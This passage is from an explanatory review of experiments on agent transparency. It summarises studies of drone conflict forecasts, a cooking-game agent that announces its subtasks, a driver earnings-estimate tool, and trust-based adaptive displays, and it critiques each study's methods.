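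Drones spent the most time dangerously close to each other in the control group and the least in the combined group, which saw both a forecast of trouble and a proposed new path. The highlight group, which saw only the forecast, and the re-route group, which saw only the proposal, were in between, with no difference between them. But the highlight also explained the new path, so the experiment can't show whether people in the combined group benefited from seeing the forecast or from understanding the proposal.

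Trust and acceptance were related only when people couldn't see the conflict. In the re-route group, students who trusted the software more tended to accept more of its paths (a correlation of 0.30). In the combined group, the correlation was only 0.09 and not statistically significant. Chien and colleagues conclude that people rely on trust when they lack the information to judge for themselves. This is encouraging for designers, because showing a scout the rubble on a map is easier than getting the scout to trust a robot.

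Trust was most strongly related to acceptance among the Turkish students and not significantly related to it among the Taiwanese students, who accepted many unexplained paths despite their lower trust in that version of the software. The researchers attribute this to cultural differences in attitudes to authority and self-protection. But the American students were studying information science while the others were studying business, and the groups may have had different experience with automation.

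Accepting more paths was usually the right choice in this experiment, because nine out of ten alerts were real and the path planner never made a mistake. The researchers did not report separately how often students accepted paths after false alarms. The results are therefore good evidence that students correctly accepted more paths, but not that they correctly rejected more. With a less reliable planner, a highlight could even mislead people. They would see that the danger was real and might approve the new path without noticing that it led into another danger.

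The highlights also had an unexpected harmful effect. Drones spent the most time in hazardous areas in the highlight group and the least in the control group. They also spent more time there in the combined group than in the re-route group. The researchers suggest that people overlooked the small dots marking hazards because they were busy with the red squares marking conflicts between drones. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers arrived at it after seeing the results, so it needs its own test. A bright warning that a robot is running late could likewise distract the scout from a gunman.

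### What a systematic review found

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 papers with experiments that compared degrees of transparency in safety-critical work. The papers were selected from 1,575 found in a search covering 2000 to early January 2021. About half of the experiments involved military tasks, and eight used the SAT model.

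They concluded that transparency shows promise for improving situation awareness and performance, without adding to workload, when people respond to an agent's proposals or supervise it. They did not draw this conclusion about people who only monitor an agent. The results also varied with the task, the type of agent and how well designers had built the information into the main display.

The review shows the direction of the effects better than their size, because it classifies each result as an improvement, a decline or no effect without averaging them. It also left out technical reports and other work without peer review, which may have excluded some experiments that found no effect. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe two earlier reviews of five experiments each, and both reached more cautious conclusions. More transparency did not consistently improve performance, and experiments that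 used the same model in similar settings produced inconsistent results.

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* describes three experiments on controlling an industrial plant. In two of them, transparency helped people work with automation that controlled individual components. In the third, the automation carried out whole procedures and had its own displays, and the benefits did not appear. The third result is important because automation that carries out procedures is more like a teammate than automation that controls single components. But the separate displays may have contributed to it, given what Van de Merwe and colleagues found about building information into the main display.

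### An agent that announced its current task

Telling people what an agent is doing now may not help them if the agent soon does something else. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) tested such announcements in the cooking game Overcooked. At every step, the agent chose one of 12 subtasks, such as putting an onion in a pot, and a second program worked out the movements.

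The messages came directly from the chosen subtask, so they correctly described what the agent was trying to do at that moment. In a pilot test, people found constant announcements overwhelming, so the researchers limited them to useful moments, such as when the person was in the agent's way, and to at most one every six seconds.

In the main experiment, 38 people, most of them experienced gamers, each played four 80-second sessions. Fourteen received no messages, 14 received them as text at the bottom of the screen and 10 heard them in a synthetic voice. People without messages scored 125 points on average and those with messages 114, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment was only large enough to detect large effects, so the messages could still have moderately raised or lowered scores.

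The groups with messages improved by 9.3 points per session, compared with 4.6 for the group without them. This difference was also not significant, but the researchers suggest that messages may help people get used to an agent. However, the groups with messages may have improved faster only because they started with lower scores. If the average scores cover all four sessions, these figures imply that those groups started about 18 points behind and finished about 4 points behind.

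The clearest result was that people felt a weaker bond with the agent when it used a voice. On a seven-point scale, the average was 4.7 without messages, 4.3 with text and 3.2 with the voice. Fernandes and Sardinha think a voice leads people to expect the agent to do what it says. This agent could announce one subtask and choose another a moment later. It wasn't committed to any subtask, so it had no stable intent that a partner could plan around. Some people in the text group didn't notice the messages until late in the experiment, so they had less chance to notice these changes. The quality of the synthetic voice may also have put people off.

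Participants wanted the agent to commit to a role for more than a moment, so that they could divide the work. They also wanted it to notice and respond to their mistakes. One suggested that it wait or propose a correction, such as telling the player to get out of the way instead of announcing that it was trying to serve a plate. The agent could not commit to a role or respond to mistakes, because it had no plan beyond the current step and no model of what the person wanted. It treated the person's position as part of the kitchen's layout.

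Nobody in the experiment received predictions, so it did not test them. But it shows that a better display may not be enough, because a designer can't display an agent's plan for the next minute if the agent doesn't make one.

### Drivers and uncertain earnings

Most of these experiments lasted minutes, so they can't show how people respond to forecasts after learning whether the forecasts were right. *Missing Pieces* (Rex Chen, Sadeh and colleagues, 2024) followed 51 drivers who worked for services such as Uber and DoorDash. For seven working days, the drivers used a tool that recommended when to work and estimated what they would earn.

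The tool had four versions. One gave a single estimate of earnings for the week, and another gave an estimate for each day. A third gave a range for the week, based on the 10th and 90th percentiles of past earnings. The fourth gave the same range but used what the researchers call hedging: it described the range as what "a driver following this schedule" would earn on average, instead of what "you" would earn.

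| Estimated average | Weekly figure | Daily figures | Range | Hedged range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust before use (1 to 5) | 3.34 | 3.63 | 4.18 | 3.37 |
| Trust during use (1 to 5) | 3.16 | 3.08 | 3.52 | 2.77 |
| Trust after use (1 to 5) | 3.59 | 3.27 | 3.52 | 3.21 |
| Continued reliance (0 to 1) | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

Drivers who saw the range started with significantly more trust than those who saw a single weekly figure, although the researchers had expected the range to reduce trust by drawing attention to possible errors. The difference was no longer significant once drivers began using the tool. Trust and reliance can also move in opposite directions. Drivers with the daily figures or the hedged range trusted the tool least during use, but were significantly more likely to keep relying on it than those with the weekly figure.

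The evidence for these differences is weak. Each group had only about 13 drivers, and none of the differences would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for comparing four groups in pairs. Only 33 drivers completed all seven days. The study also counted anyone who did not complete the next day's survey as no longer relying on the tool, so it would treat a driver who had only tired of surveys as one who had rejected the tool's advice.

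The perceived accuracy of the estimates had a clearer effect. Among equally trusting drivers, those who felt they had earned at least as much as the tool predicted were more likely to keep relying on it (0.63 against 0.41).

In interviews, three of the four drivers who had seen a range said they liked it. All three paid attention to the optimistic figure, but two thought the pessimistic one was too low to believe, and one of them lost trust in the tool partly because of this. The range described how much earnings varied among drivers in general, and an experienced driver might rarely earn as little as the pessimistic figure. A robot could make the same mistake by giving the scout a range of finishing times based on every road it has searched. On a smooth road, the worst of those times would seem absurd, and the scout might then ignore the range on a road where it mattered.

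### Adjusting what people see

Since the best amount of information depends on the person and the moment, an agent could adjust it during the task. In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) tested this with simulated missions in which people searched buildings for gunmen. A robot surveyed each building and recommended light or heavy armour. Searching took 3 seconds in light armour and 7 in heavy armour, but anyone who met gunmen in light armour lost another 20 seconds.

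This task shows why a probability can be more useful than a yes-or-no prediction. If *p* is the chance of gunmen, light armour takes an average of 3 + 20*p* seconds, so heavy armour is faster whenever *p* is above 20%. A robot that estimates a 30% chance might report that there are probably no gunmen, even though the person should wear heavy armour. In the least transparent version, the robot reported only whether gunmen were present and which armour to wear. A more transparent version added a bar showing the level of danger.

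Akash and colleagues built a model that estimates whether a person's trust and workload are high or low. It infers trust from whether the person follows the robot's advice, and workload from how long they take to respond. The system then chooses how much information to show next. The researchers conclude that teams can perform better when the amount of information is adjusted in this way.

The results from Chien and colleagues cast some doubt on the first of these inferences. When people could see the reason for a recommendation, their trust no longer predicted whether they followed it. Someone who rejects well-explained advice may trust the robot but disagree with the advice. Response time is also ambiguous, because a slow scout may be overloaded or thinking carefully about a forecast. If the system then shows less, it could remove the information the scout is using. Letting people ask for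 more or less detail would avoid this problem, but only when they have time to ask.

### From volunteers to working teams

Trained operators could respond differently from the students and gamers in most of these experiments. They already know the task, so they may learn nothing new from a forecast. Fernandes and Sardinha describe earlier research with the game Minecraft in which status messages helped novices, while experts did worse when the agent explained itself. But experienced operators may be better at recognising an unrealistic forecast, and they have more reason to take forecasts seriously because their mistakes can have worse consequences than lost points in a game.

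Experiments also have to include frequent errors to measure how people deal with them. Mercado and colleagues' agent was wrong in three missions out of eight, so participants had regular reminders to be careful. If an agent fails in one mission out of 1,000, someone who does 24 missions has about a 2% chance of seeing a failure. An experiment of that length would reveal little about whether people become complacent after months of good advice.

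People using agents that work for hours or days read the forecasts between other tasks, and the forecasts may change several times before anyone looks. The drivers' experience is probably a better guide to this situation than a ten-minute simulation. But someone who has delegated a whole project to an agent depends on forecasts much more than the drivers did, since a driver could ignore the tool and work as usual.

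People make better use of a recommendation when they can see the problem it is meant to solve. This finding is the most likely to carry over because it doesn't depend on much knowledge of drones or long experience with the software, though the size of the benefit will probably differ. A team that adopts a display of future difficulties could measure the benefit by recording each forecast, what people did about it and what happened. It should count correct acceptances and correct rejections separately, and occasionally include known errors in training exercises, since real errors may be too rare to show whether people are still checking.
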